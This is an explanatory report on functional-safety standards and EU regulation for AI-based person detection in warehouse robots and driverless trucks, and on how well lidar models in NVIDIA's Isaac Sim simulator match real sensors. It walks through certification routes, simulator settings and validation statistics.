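ISO 3691-4 is the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, including the mobile robots that carry goods around warehouses. It requires these trucks to have sensors that detect people in their intended path and meet at least performance level d (PL d), as the chipmaker Texas Instruments (2025) explains in a guide to radar sensors. The sensors must also comply with IEC 61496, the series of standards for protective sensors.

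Under the PL d requirement, SICK's safeVisionary2 camera, which is rated PL c, cannot be a truck's only means of detecting people in its path. The second requirement is harder for a neural network to meet, because the part of IEC 61496 on laser scanners does not address complex object classification. A truck maker can meet both requirements by using a safety laser scanner to detect people, and can use the network for navigation.

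ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, which are mostly arms. Part 1 deals with the robot and Part 2 with the cell around it. The 2011 edition generally required PL d and Category 3 unless a risk assessment justified another level. The 2025 edition is more explicit about individual safety functions and includes ISO's previously separate rules for people and robots sharing a workspace.

In a cell where a robot arm stacks boxes and a worker sometimes walks in to replace the pallet, the builder has to identify the hazards, choose safety functions such as stopping the arm when someone enters, and place the sensor far enough away that the arm can stop before the worker reaches it. If a neural network detects the worker, it is part of that safety function. A PL d controller behind the network is not enough, because the whole function has to reach the required performance level.

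Two-legged robots need different rules because they may fall over when the power goes off. ISO is writing ISO 25785-1 for robots that must balance actively. In June 2026, NVIDIA listed it among the standards it was contributing to, and ISO does not appear to have published it by December. Humanoid makers therefore cannot yet obtain certification to the standard.

### Standards for AI and functional insufficiencies

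The machine standards specify how dependable a safety function must be, but they offer little guidance on determining how dependable a neural network is. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, addresses this problem. It covers AI that performs a safety function, such as a network that commands a stop; conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, such as a scanner that can override a navigation network; and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

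TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can check line by line might be in Class I, while a deep network that detects people would be in Class II at best. The network's developer would have to specify the properties it needs, such as robustness to dim light, and show by testing and analysis that it has them.

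As a technical report, TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements, so nobody can be certified to it. Assessors can still use it as guidance. NVIDIA's laboratory, for example, is using it with IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 to inspect Agility's humanoid.

ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. According to the British standards organisation BSI, it covers the same three uses of AI, gives specific details on machine learning, and discusses in general terms how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The comment period for a draft of the examples ended on 11 April 2026, and NVIDIA still described the specification as "upcoming" in June. None of the parts appears to have been published by December 2026. Assessors will be able to check a learned person detector against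 the requirements part once it is published, but a company that advertises compliance today can only be referring to a draft.

Carmakers have two further documents. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with functional insufficiencies. Its users look for triggering conditions, such as a pedestrian in a dark coat stepping out from behind a van at dusk. They test the conditions they know about and search for others, for example by driving on many different roads. For a learned person detector, the evidence would include detection results for each known condition and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not specify a maximum miss rate, so the company must choose and defend one. Certification to ISO 21448, such as Hesai's, covers only the company's development process.

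ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and complements ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the automotive standard for faults in electronics. It covers data in detail. For example, if a detector has to recognise kneeling people up to 30 metres away, the developer needs enough examples of kneeling people at those distances, accurate labels, and separate data for the final test. The developer combines this evidence into a safety argument and continues to monitor the detector after release. Assessors can check a company's process or safety argument against ISO/PAS 8800, but it sets no maximum miss rate, so two compliant detectors could miss very different shares of people.

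A warehouse robot is outside the scope of both automotive documents. Its maker can use their methods, but doing so does not give the robot a performance level (PL).

### What changes in the EU in January 2027

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It covers machines and separately sold safety components, including software, but excludes cars and lorries that fall under the EU's vehicle approval rules.

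The regulation provides three routes to the market:

- **Part A of its Annex I** lists six categories that always need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised for this work. Two of them concern "self-evolving" systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Item 5 covers those sold separately as safety components, and item 6 covers those built into a machine.
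- **Part B** includes protective devices that detect people, and logic units such as safety controllers. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, manufacturers may declare these compliant themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they need a notified body.
- **Machines on neither list**, including driverless trucks, need no notified body. The manufacturer carries out the assessment itself.

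A safety scanner falls under Part B, so its manufacturer needs a notified body as long as IEC 61496 is not harmonised. This could change, because in April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first list of harmonised standards under the new regulation.

A category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious potential risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risk. The Commission can move a category to Part B when circumstances change. A good harmonised standard for learned detectors might therefore eventually let their makers do without a notified body.

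The regulation also requires self-evolving control systems to stay within defined limits, record their safety-related decisions and allow people to correct them. If a robot drives towards a worker, the record could show whether the network missed the worker or the planner chose the wrong path, much as the Uber car's data did after the Tempe crash. The regulation sets no maximum miss rate for these systems.

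A notified body's type-examination certificate is valid for at most five years, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). A robot maker might want to retrain its network several times in that period. A planned update is not a "substantial modification" under the regulation, because the term covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, but the maker must still establish whether the certificate is valid for the new version.

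### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

Most neural networks in machines learn only during training. The developer then freezes the network's parameters, so the same input produces essentially the same output. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and experts disagree about whether the term covers such networks.

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the risk comes from learned behaviour that is hard to predict, whether the learning happens before or after the sale. A frozen network can still respond unexpectedly to a worker in an unfamiliar posture.

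TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of five German testing companies, takes the opposite view. Its *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) concludes that the regulation's rules on self-evolving systems do not cover fully trained ones.

Both organisations had reasons to favour their own readings. Intertek sells compliance services for the regulation, so a broad reading brings it more business. TÜV AI.Lab was arguing that machinery law covers too little AI to replace the EU's AI Act, and a narrow reading supports that argument.

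The wording favours the narrow reading. If every system trained by machine learning were self-evolving, the word "self-evolving" would add nothing. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French technical publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. The regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" after it reaches the market, and a frozen network does not evolve after that point.

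The purpose of Part A supports the broad reading. One reason for including a category in Part A is that the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain, and a frozen network's miss rate is also hard to establish. Freezing a network makes it easier to test, because the warehouse uses the same version the company tested, but it does not make the network err less often.

The dispute matters less for a learned person detector sold as a separate safety component. Even under the narrow reading, it would fall under Part B as a protective device that detects people. Its maker could avoid a notified body only by applying harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements, and there appear to be none for learned person detection.

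The choice between the two readings matters much more when a robot maker builds its own detector into its robot, because the Part B entry seems to apply only to devices sold separately. Under the broad reading, item 6 requires a notified body to assess the built-in detector, but under the narrow reading the robot maker could do the assessment. In that case, the same network could need independent assessment if a supplier sold it but not if the robot maker developed it.

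The Commission is preparing an official guide to the regulation, and although the guide will not be legally binding, it could help settle the question. The Commission released four chapters in autumn 2026, but in October the editorial group had still not agreed on the draft about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

Four industry associations had asked for the provisions on self-evolving systems to be delayed by at least 24 months, partly because the provisions were unclear. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that independent assessment was crucial for such machines. The associations dropped the request in March 2026 without giving a reason, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. A company whose robot has a built-in detector therefore has to decide how to interpret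 the provisions before January. Going to a notified body takes time and money, but it is the safer choice if the authorities later adopt the broad interpretation.

### How the AI Act applies to machinery

The EU's AI Act has its own requirements for high-risk AI, which includes some safety components. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed when these requirements apply and how they apply to machines. High-risk systems in areas such as employment and education must comply from 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

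Most of the AI Act's requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

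TÜV AI.Lab had warned in March that moving whole sectors out of the AI Act's direct scope could leave their AI unregulated for five to ten years. The fixed date reduces that risk for machinery. But if the Commission misses the date, the AI Act's own requirements will not automatically apply instead.

The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only improves performance or convenience. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system still counts if its failure would endanger people's health and safety. A network that only finds the fastest route through a warehouse would probably be outside the definition, while one that controls when a forklift's scanner is muted would probably be inside it, even if the owner bought it to load trailers faster.

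The dispute over frozen networks could also affect how the AI Act applies, because the Act treats a safety component in a product as high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. If a built-in, frozen detector does not trigger that assessment, its maker could argue that the high-risk requirements due in 2028 do not apply either.

### One robot, several rules

Suppose a company sells a driverless pallet truck in the EU in February 2027. A certified scanner can stop the truck at any time, and the company's own neural network detects people in 3D lidar data. The rules for the network depend on what the truck uses it for.

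| Part of the truck | Main standards | Who assesses it in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scanner | IEC 61496; at least PL d under ISO 3691-4 | A notified body, unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant |
| Safety controller, bought separately | ISO 13849 or IEC 61508 | As for the scanner |
| Network that only plans routes and slows the truck early | No PL required; TR 5469 offers guidance | The truck maker, as part of the whole truck |
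| Network that can mute the scanner | The PL of the safety function; TS 22440 once published | A notified body if the network counts as self-evolving; otherwise the truck maker |
| Whole truck | ISO 3691-4 | The truck maker |

The network in the third row needs no PL because the scanner protects people even when the network misses them. The maker still has to include the network in its risk assessment because the network can cause injuries that the scanner will not prevent, for example by braking the machine so sharply that its load falls off.

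A software update could move the network from the third row to the fourth even if the network's parameters stay the same. If the new software lets the network shrink the protective field when it detects nobody nearby, the field can be too small to protect a person the network misses. The maker would then have to show that the network meets the required PL, which was not necessary before.

### Inspection reports, certificates and declarations

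The truck may come with several documents with similar names. An inspection report describes what inspectors found when they examined a particular design or product. If the truck used NVIDIA's safety platform, NVIDIA's laboratory could inspect whether the maker had integrated it correctly. The laboratory would issue both a report and an "Inspection Certificate", but an outside body would still decide on the final certification. A buyer who sees only the word "certificate" could easily mistake the Inspection Certificate for that final certification.

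A component certificate, such as the scanner's, covers only that type of component. A notified body's certificate for the network would be similarly narrow, because the notified bodies have agreed that under item 6 they assess only the embedded learning system, not the rest of the machine.

The whole truck needs an EU declaration of conformity, in which the maker takes responsibility for meeting all applicable legal requirements, including those for the brakes, the size of the protective fields and the user instructions. The maker then puts the CE mark on the truck. Since driverless trucks are on neither list, the mark does not mean that an independent body has examined the truck as a whole.

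The bodies that issue these documents also differ in how independent they are. A notified body must not design, make or supply the products it assesses, or advise companies on them. Its staff's pay must not depend on how many assessments they do or on the results. NVIDIA's laboratory could therefore hardly serve as the notified body for a truck that uses NVIDIA's safety hardware and software.

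## What is a "certified" sensor model in a simulator, and how is it used?

In Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, a "certified" lidar is a simulation model that was tested before release and whose configuration the lidar's manufacturer has verified. The label is not a functional safety grade. Developers can use such a model to compare sensor positions, generate training data and try out a robot's software.

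### What the manufacturer has checked

The "certified" label has little to do with functional safety. In the catalogue of simulated sensors for version 6.0, NVIDIA applies it to SICK's microScan3 and nanoScan3 safety scanners, but also to the LMS4000, an ordinary SICK lidar for measuring goods in logistics, and to a Tashan Technology tactile sensor that measures touch forces on a robot. The catalogue's Ouster and Hesai lidars don't have the label, though they may still be accurate.

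NVIDIA does not specify there which tests a configuration undergoes or how closely its output must match the real device. SICK gives slightly more detail about its own models, saying that its specialists based them on the optical parameters of the real sensors and validated them.

The label is still useful because the manufacturer knows details that a data sheet may leave out, such as the order in which the lasers fire, and can notice if someone has entered a value wrongly. Without a certified model, users may have to work from the data sheet alone. For example, when a user asked NVIDIA's developer forum for a model of a new RoboSense lidar (*Support Robosense Airy (LiDAR) Asset*), they were told that none existed but that they could approximate the lidar from its data sheet.

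### How the simulator produces a point cloud

According to NVIDIA's *Omniverse Lidar Extension*, a single configurable program simulates all of these lidars. The simulated products differ mainly in their settings. The table shows the most important settings for the ML-30s+, a certified short-range automotive lidar from the Chinese manufacturer ZVISION.

| Setting | Value | Effect in the simulation |
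|---|---|---|
| Scan rate | 10 per second | How often the lidar completes a point cloud |
| Emitters | 51,200 | How many beams make up a scan |
| Near and far range | 0.2 m and 45 m | Discards echoes from outside these limits |
| Reflectance threshold | 10% at 270 m | How dark a surface can be before its echo is lost |
| Wavelength | 905 nm | How strongly each material reflects the light |
| Pulse length | 6 ns | How close together two echoes can be before they merge |
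| Direction error | 0.025° (standard deviation) | Shifts each beam slightly at random |
| Range accuracy | 0.03 m | Scales a random distance error that grows with distance |
| Maximum returns | 2 per beam | Lets one beam record, for example, a window and the wall behind it |

The ML-30s+ has no rotating parts, so its firing pattern is a fixed list of beam directions. With 51,200 beams ten times a second, it can produce up to about a million points a second. For a rotating lidar, the simulator fires a column of beams, turns by a small angle and fires again. The angle between firings is:

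*Δθ = 360° × scan rate / firing rate*

Ten turns a second and 36,000 firings a second, for example, give a spacing of 0.1 degrees.

For each beam, the simulator then traces a ray through the virtual scene until it meets a surface. The distance, the angle at which the ray strikes and the surface's material determine how much light comes back. If the material lets light through, the ray can continue to whatever is behind it. The simulator discards echoes that are too weak, adds the random errors and outputs the remaining points as x, y and z coordinates or as distances and angles. Each point can also include its brightness and measurement time.

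In their paper *NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues (2026) compared nine robot simulators and found strong built-in support for ray tracing only in Isaac Sim. One of the researchers works for NVIDIA.

### A certified setting that looks wrong

The reflectance threshold of the ML-30s+ is odd. It implies that a surface reflecting 10% of the light would still produce a usable echo 270 metres away, six times the lidar's far range. (NVIDIA describes the unit as a percentage, but the listed value of 0.1 almost certainly means 10%, the usual reference value.) If the simulation follows the lidar range equation, the darkest surface it can detect at distance *R* has a reflectance of:

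*ρ_min = 10% × (R / 270 m)²*

At 45 metres this is about 0.28%. A person in very dark clothes, which reflect about 1.8%, would therefore never be too dark for the simulated lidar to detect within its range. If the real lidar detected a 10% target only up to 45 metres, it could not detect the same person beyond about 19 metres.

NVIDIA lists the same 270 metres for ZVISION's long-range lidar, the ML-Xs. Someone may have copied the value from one model to the other, or there may be a good reason for the match. A developer should check the figure with ZVISION before using this model to estimate how far away a truck can detect dark clothing.

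### What the virtual world is made of

A simulated worker's coat needs a material label for the lidar as well as a colour for the camera. NVIDIA's *Materials* lists 47 base materials, including fabric, skin, leather and clear glass. A developer can add a coating, such as paint, or an attribute, such as "retroreflective" for the strips on a high-visibility vest. By default, a surface without a label scatters light in a simple way, like a matt surface.

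By default, the simulator ignores a surface's visible colour when it calculates the lidar echo. This is partly reasonable, because a fabric that looks black may reflect infrared light well. But a black coat and a white shirt, both labelled "fabric", then reflect equally well in the simulator, so a test with differently coloured clothes doesn't show how the lidar would respond to dark clothing. To imitate the black cylinder used in scanner certification, a developer can choose the material "calibration_lambertian", set its reflectance to 0.018 and switch on the option that makes the simulator use this value.

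A material's lidar label may also revert to "none" when someone reopens the scene if the material has no visual shader, the part of the file that describes its appearance. NVIDIA's programming tool used to create missing shaders automatically, but the current version, 6.2, does not, according to NVIDIA's *Release notes*.

Rain is the only weather the lidar model includes. The developer sets a rate in millimetres an hour, and the program derives everything else from it, including the sizes of the drops, although real rain at a given rate can have different drop sizes. NVIDIA plans to add fog, haze and snow. Until then, a developer who wants to test whether a truck can detect a worker in fog needs another model.

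### Setting up a test

Suppose a company wants to test its pallet truck in a virtual warehouse, where a worker steps out from behind a rack. The truck carries a microScan3 at the front and a 3D lidar on its mast.

Isaac Sim stores sensor models as files in OpenUSD, a format for 3D scenes. A developer can load one from a menu or, as NVIDIA's *RTX Lidar Sensor* explains, with a few lines of code. For most SICK lidars, the developer also chooses a product version and a profile, which sets values such as the scan frequency. The microScan3 has six profiles.

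The developer attaches each sensor to the truck at the planned height and angle, for example with the scan plane 150 millimetres above the floor. The simulator can ignore objects very close to a lidar, so that its beams don't hit the model of its own housing. But this setting could also make the simulator ignore a bumper that would block the real beams.

The floor, racks, pallets and worker's clothes in the simulated scene need material labels. NVIDIA's *RTX Sensor Non-Visual Materials* says that changes to the labels take effect only after the developer saves and reloads the scene.

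One setting controls how often a simulated lidar completes a scan, and another controls how often the simulator calculates the lidar's output. The two must be equal. If a developer raises the scan rate from 10 to 20 scans a second without changing the other setting, the lidar delivers only partial scans, and the simulator logs no error (NVIDIA's *Multi-Tick Rendering*). The perception software could then mistake the missing part of the warehouse for free space.

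A lidar that turns ten times a second takes 100 milliseconds to complete a scan. A truck travelling at 2.5 metres per second moves 250 millimetres in that time, so its lidar measures the beginning and end of the scan from different places, and a straight wall can appear bent. Isaac Sim can reproduce this distortion when a setting called Motion BVH is on. The setting was on by default in version 5.0, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, but is off by default in version 6.0 because it slows the simulation (NVIDIA's *RTX Sensors*). The same test can therefore produce different point clouds after an upgrade, even if the lidar and warehouse are unchanged.

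**Publishing the data.** Isaac Sim can send the readings to ROS 2, a widely used set of open-source programs for robots, as a 3D point cloud or a flat laser scan. If the real truck also uses ROS 2, its perception software can receive the simulated data with few changes.

The neural network searches the point cloud for the worker, the planner computes a path, and the simulator moves the truck along it. The simulator then generates the next scan from the truck's new position. This closed loop is the main advantage over replaying a recording, in which the truck would follow the same path whatever the software outputs.

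The simulator stores the worker's exact position, so the company can check the network's output against it in every frame. The simulator can also record which object each point belongs to. If no points fall on the worker, no network could have detected the worker directly, but if 50 points do and the network still detects nobody, the fault is in the network. These two cases are much harder to tell apart on a real truck.

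The object labels are not part of the default output, and a known problem can remove them. If two sensors in a scene are set to output different amounts of extra data, both use the setting of the one attached last. The log should also include the simulator's version, the sensor profile and any changed settings. For example, version 6.0 merged several of SICK's models into product families, so some old names no longer work in code.

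A simulated lidar's point cloud is worth checking before trusting any results. In a forum thread titled *Isaac sim 6.0 What are the functions of the RTX Sensor?*, a user of a generic example lidar complained that the points were too clean for the materials in the scene. NVIDIA's staff replied that this seemed to be a bug and later asked for more details, so the cause remains unclear. Running several simulated lidars together to save computing time can also thin out the data. By default, each lidar in a group of four produces about a quarter of its usual points.

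### Can the simulated scanner test a stop function?

Developers can use the microScan3 and nanoScan3 models in Isaac Sim's catalogue to check what the scanners can reach. The simulated nanoScan3 takes a reading every 0.17 degrees. At three metres, the maximum range of the real device's protective field, neighbouring beams are about 9 millimetres apart, so roughly eight hit a leg 70 millimetres wide. A developer can also move the scanner around the truck to see where a wheel or a fork blocks the beams.

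NVIDIA refers users who need a more detailed model, "including definition and evaluation of safety fields", to SICK. This implies that the standard models have no protective fields. The microScan3's profiles do list a "protective field range" of 4, 5.5 or 9 metres, but that figure identifies the version of the scanner, and choosing the 9-metre profile does not create a 9-metre field. If the developer adds nothing else, the truck will drive into the worker even when the scanner's beams hit their legs.

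A developer can write a program that compares each distance with the outline of a field and stops the truck when something is inside. This is a reasonable way to check whether a field is long enough or overlaps the racks in a narrow aisle. But it tests the developer's imitation of the scanner, which may behave differently from SICK's software. If the program reacts after one scan while the real scanner waits for two, the simulated truck starts braking 30 milliseconds too early, which at 2.5 metres per second makes the stopping distance 75 millimetres too short.

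Field switching is harder to imitate. The real microScan3 can store up to 128 fields and monitor eight protective fields at once, according to DigiKey's *microScan Safety Laser Scanner*. A simple program could switch between fields instantly and miss a problem that occurs during the change. It also won't reproduce the scanner's self-tests or its lock-out after a fault unless the developer adds them.

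A model that includes SICK's field evaluation would avoid some of these differences. In SICK's *Digital sensor twins*, Samir Belgharda, a manager at the company, describes virtual safety scanners whose protective fields engineers can configure before the plant exists. Previously they could enter the settings only on the finished machine, which took time and was sometimes dangerous. SICK hopes engineers will eventually be able to transfer the virtual settings directly to the real plant. Any errors in them would transfer too, so somebody would still have to check the protective field with a test piece in front of the real scanner.

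Even the standard models can help with safety work at the design stage. In *OmniABiD*, Plahl, Katranis and colleagues used Isaac Sim to create safe and dangerous encounters between a person and a robot arm, and compared their risk-monitoring results with those from real encounters.

### Exchange standards for vehicles

Isaac Sim's certified lidar models are lists of settings, so they depend on NVIDIA's software to trace the rays. A car company may use several simulators and receive models from many suppliers, so the car industry has developed standards for connecting models to simulators.

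The Open Simulation Interface (OSI), from the automotive standards association ASAM, defines the messages that a simulator and a sensor model exchange. One message gives the true position, size and speed of every object around the car. A lidar model takes this kind of information as input and returns its detections in another message. If a simulator and a lidar model both use OSI, distance is defined the same way in both, with the same units and measured from the same point on the car.

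The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) defines how to package and run a model. The package, called a Functional Mock-up Unit (FMU), is a compressed file that contains the model's code and a description of its inputs and outputs. The simulator supplies the inputs, advances the model by, say, 10 milliseconds, and reads the outputs. A supplier can deliver the code in compiled form, which helps protect its trade secrets. A company can combine the two standards by putting a lidar model that uses OSI messages inside an FMU.

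FMI is also used outside the car industry. The German company Schmersal offers FMUs for some of its machine safety components, according to its *4D models of safety-related components*. One is for the AZM40, an interlock that keeps a guard door locked while a machine is dangerous. The virtual version reproduces the interlock's signals and control sequences as well as its shape, so an engineer can check that a machine's control program waits for the door to lock. The standard microScan3 model lacks this kind of behaviour.

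Neither OSI nor FMI requires a model to be accurate, so a lidar model that unrealistically detected every pedestrian in any fog could comply with both. Isaac Sim's "certified" label goes further in that respect, because the manufacturer has at least compared the settings with the product.

### Connecting the simulation to a real controller

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, one or more real devices work with a simulation of everything around them. For the pallet truck, the real device could be the safety controller. When the simulated worker enters the protective field, an interface switches off two real 24-volt signals, just as the scanner would. The controller responds with a brake command, which the interface passes to the simulator, and the virtual truck slows.

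The company can then test faults that would be risky or awkward to create on a moving truck. It might leave one of the two signals on, cut a cable, or switch to the wrong field at full speed, and check each time that the controller stops the truck. It can repeat these tests every night with new controller software.

Industry already uses such set-ups to test production machines. FAPS, a production engineering institute at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, lists two suitable programs. One can imitate a factory's data network as well as its machines (FAPS's *industrialphysics 2*). The other, ISG-virtuos, runs in deterministic real time according to FAPS, which means that every calculation finishes by a fixed deadline. Schmersal's interlock model can also run in ISG-virtuos.

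Real time matters because a real controller can't slow down to match the simulation. Isaac Sim's clock can run slower or faster than a real one. If the timeline is set to 60 updates a second but the program runs at only 30, the virtual warehouse moves at half speed. While the controller takes 100 milliseconds to react, only 50 milliseconds pass in the simulation. A truck travelling at 2.5 metres per second then covers 125 millimetres before it brakes, instead of 250. The test makes the truck look safer than it is, with no visible sign of an error.

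Ray-traced lidar makes this more likely, because a crowded scene can take longer to calculate than an empty one. The company therefore has to compare the two clocks throughout the test and discard any run in which they drift apart. The clocks don't need to match when developers are generating training data, so they often let the simulation run as fast as the computer allows.

The real device can also be the computer that runs the neural network. The company feeds it simulated point clouds and measures how long it takes to report a worker, including any delays when the processor is hot or running other tasks. Sending the data as ROS 2 messages leaves out the packet losses that can affect a real lidar's readings. For some lidars, NVIDIA's software can convert the simulated readings into the manufacturer's packet format and save them to a file. The company could replay the file over a real network,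 drop some packets, and check whether the perception software treats the gaps as free space.

In all these tests the brakes, tyres and floor remain simulated. A virtual truck's braking rate, such as 1 m/s², is a number someone entered, so the company still has to measure the stopping distance on a real, fully loaded truck.

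## How well do simulated sensors match real ones, and what can simulation prove?

A good simulated lidar sends beams in nearly the same directions as the real one and, in clear air, gets roughly as many points from a simple target. It is much less reliable at reproducing rare events, such as a scan in which the target almost disappears. Simulation is therefore good evidence of what a sensor's beams can reach, but it can't reliably show how often the sensor misses people.

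### Three tests of a simulated lidar

In a specification test, engineers compare the simulated lidar's beam angles, timing and range with the manufacturer's values. In a measurement test, they put the real lidar in front of a target, build the same scene in the simulator and compare the two point clouds. In a perception test, they run the same neural network on both point clouds and compare what it detects. Isaac Sim's "Certified" label comes closest to a specification test.

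A simulated lidar can pass a specification test but fail a measurement test, because a specification leaves out much of what affects a real echo, such as creases in a coat or glare from the sun. It can also pass a measurement test but fail a perception test, because the right number of points on a simulated worker may still form a smooth, upright figure that a network recognises more easily than a real person in a loose jacket.

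### Why matching the data sheet is not enough

*A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues, 2026) compared a real 128-laser lidar with three simulated versions of it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In separate runs, a pedestrian and a vehicle moved away from the lidar at walking pace. The researchers counted the points inside a box around the target and averaged the counts for each metre of distance.

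They then calculated a Density Similarity Score from the average number of real points *rᵢ* and simulated points *sᵢ* in each of *N* distance intervals:

*DSS = max(0, 1 − (1/N) Σ |sᵢ − rᵢ| / rᵢ)*

A score of 1 means that the counts agree at every distance, and 0.6 means that they differ by 40% on average.

| Simulated configuration | Pedestrian | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Data-sheet totals, evenly spaced beams | 0.213 | 0.267 |
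| Dense central beams only | 0.558 | 0.656 |
| The real lidar's beam angles | 0.559 | 0.709 |

The first configuration matched the real lidar's number of lasers, points per second and vertical field of view, but CARLA spaces the beams evenly, about 0.31 degrees apart. The real lidar concentrates 104 of its 128 beams near the horizon, about 0.1 degrees apart. The real lidar therefore puts about 19 rows of points on a person 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away, while the simulated one puts six. When the person is close to the lidar, much of their body is below the closely spaced beams, so the simulated lidar produces too many points.

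The researchers had to change CARLA's source code to enter the real beam angles. Even then, the pedestrian's counts were off by 44% on average. Some of this error probably came from differences between the real and virtual pedestrians' bodies. The scores are also rough because the team analysed only one run for each combination.

An average over all distances can also hide a dangerous error. For the pedestrian, the configuration with only the central beams scored almost the same as the one with the correct angles. But its lowest beam points only 6.5 degrees downwards. If the lidar is 2 metres above the ground, that beam is 1.4 metres high at a distance of 5 metres, so it would pass over a small child. A truck maker should look at the score for the distances at which the truck has to stop.

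### NVIDIA's measurements on a test track

NVIDIA did an older and more detailed validation for DRIVE Sim, its simulator for self-driving cars. In the specification test, NVIDIA found that the simulated beams deviated from their specified angles and firing times only by the small random errors its engineers had deliberately added.

For the measurement test, the team mounted a rotating lidar on a car at a test site in California. They placed panels reflecting 5% and 84% of the light at five distances from about 7.5 to 102 metres, and recorded at least 200 point clouds at each distance. They repeated the test with a sheet of clear plexiglass a metre in front of the panel, and built the same scenes in the simulator.

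The main measure was the hit ratio, the number of points returned from a chosen area of the panel divided by the number expected from the firing pattern. The next table gives the averages for the 5% panel from NVIDIA's data tables.

| Distance | Real hit ratio | Simulated hit ratio | Difference relative to real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.967 | 0.973 | +0.6% |
| 12 m | 0.924 | 0.958 | +3.7% |
| 22 m | 0.921 | 0.973 | +5.7% |
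| 52 m | 0.960 | 0.938 | −2.3% |
| 101.5 m | 0.933 | 0.957 | +2.5% |
| 24 m, behind plexiglass | 0.913 | 0.967 | +6.0% |
| 53 m, behind plexiglass | 0.947 | 0.866 | −8.6% |
| 103 m, behind plexiglass | 0.588 | 0.779 | +32.7% |

NVIDIA states that the error without plexiglass was less than 5% at every distance, but the values in its tables give an error of 5.7% at 22 metres. The graph captions differ slightly from the tables. They give simulated ratios of 0.992 at 22 metres and 0.95 at 101.5 metres, and the 22-metre ratio would make the error there 7.8%.

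This is still close agreement for a simulator, but a small relative error in the number of points returned can mean a large relative error in the number lost. At 22 metres the real lidar lost 7.9% of the expected points. The simulated lidar lost 2.7% according to the table and 0.8% according to the caption, which is about a third or a tenth as many.

The plexiglass results were much worse at long range. With the 84% panel at 103 metres, the ratio was 0.46 for the real lidar and 0.78 for the simulated one. NVIDIA calls this a 41% error, dividing the difference by the simulated value. Divided by the measured value, the error is 68%. NVIDIA attributes much of it to sunlight glinting off the plexiglass, which the simulator did not include.

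At about 8 metres, the simulated echo from the dark panel was also twice as strong as the real one. NVIDIA suspects that the panel's condition and the lidar's calibration caused the difference. In an earlier experiment with the same type of lidar, the real echo was within 7% of the simulated value. The two real experiments therefore disagreed by about a factor of two, and no single setting could match both. By the lidar range equation, a developer who assumed echoes twice as strong as the real ones would expect to detect dark clothes at up to 20.9 metres, when the real limit was 14.8 metres.

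NVIDIA kept the simulation's settings fixed throughout, which makes the comparison fairer. It adds that a user could tune the model to match any set of measurements. A model tuned this way needs to be tested against a second set, because it is bound to match the first.

### Why too little variation is dangerous

At 101.5 metres, the average hit ratio was 0.933 for the real lidar and 0.95 for the simulated one, according to the captions, a difference of less than 2%. But the standard deviation across point clouds was 0.22 for the real lidar and 0.087 for the simulated one.

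Suppose a neural network can recognise a target only if at least half of the expected points come back. If the hit ratios were normally distributed, the average would be this many standard deviations above the threshold:

*Real: (0.933 − 0.5) / 0.22 ≈ 1.97*

*Simulated: (0.95 − 0.5) / 0.087 ≈ 5.17*

The real lidar would then fall short in about one point cloud in 41, and the simulated lidar in about one in nine million. A company that tested its network only in this simulator might never encounter the problem.

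Hit ratios are not normally distributed, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. But if the ratio cannot exceed 1, the real average and spread mean that at least 4% of the point clouds lost more than half of the expected points, while the simulated average and spread are possible without any such point clouds.

NVIDIA concludes that the real and simulated standard deviations differ by less than a factor of two for all measurements, but for the hit ratio on the 5% panel they differ by a factor of 2.5 at 101.5 metres and six at 22.5 metres. NVIDIA attributes the larger variation in the real measurements partly to the rotating lidar, whose beams do not land in exactly the same places on every turn.

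### Separating bias from scatter

Engineers need to know whether a simulation is wrong on average, which is bias, or varies by the wrong amount, which is scatter. One statistical measure that separates the two is the Wasserstein distance. To calculate it from 200 real and 200 simulated hit ratios, an engineer sorts both lists, pairs the smallest real value with the smallest simulated one, and so on, and takes the root mean square of the 200 differences. If the two distributions have the same shape, the result *W* depends only on their averages *μ* and standard deviations *σ*:

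*W² = (μ_sim − μ_real)² + (σ_sim − σ_real)²*

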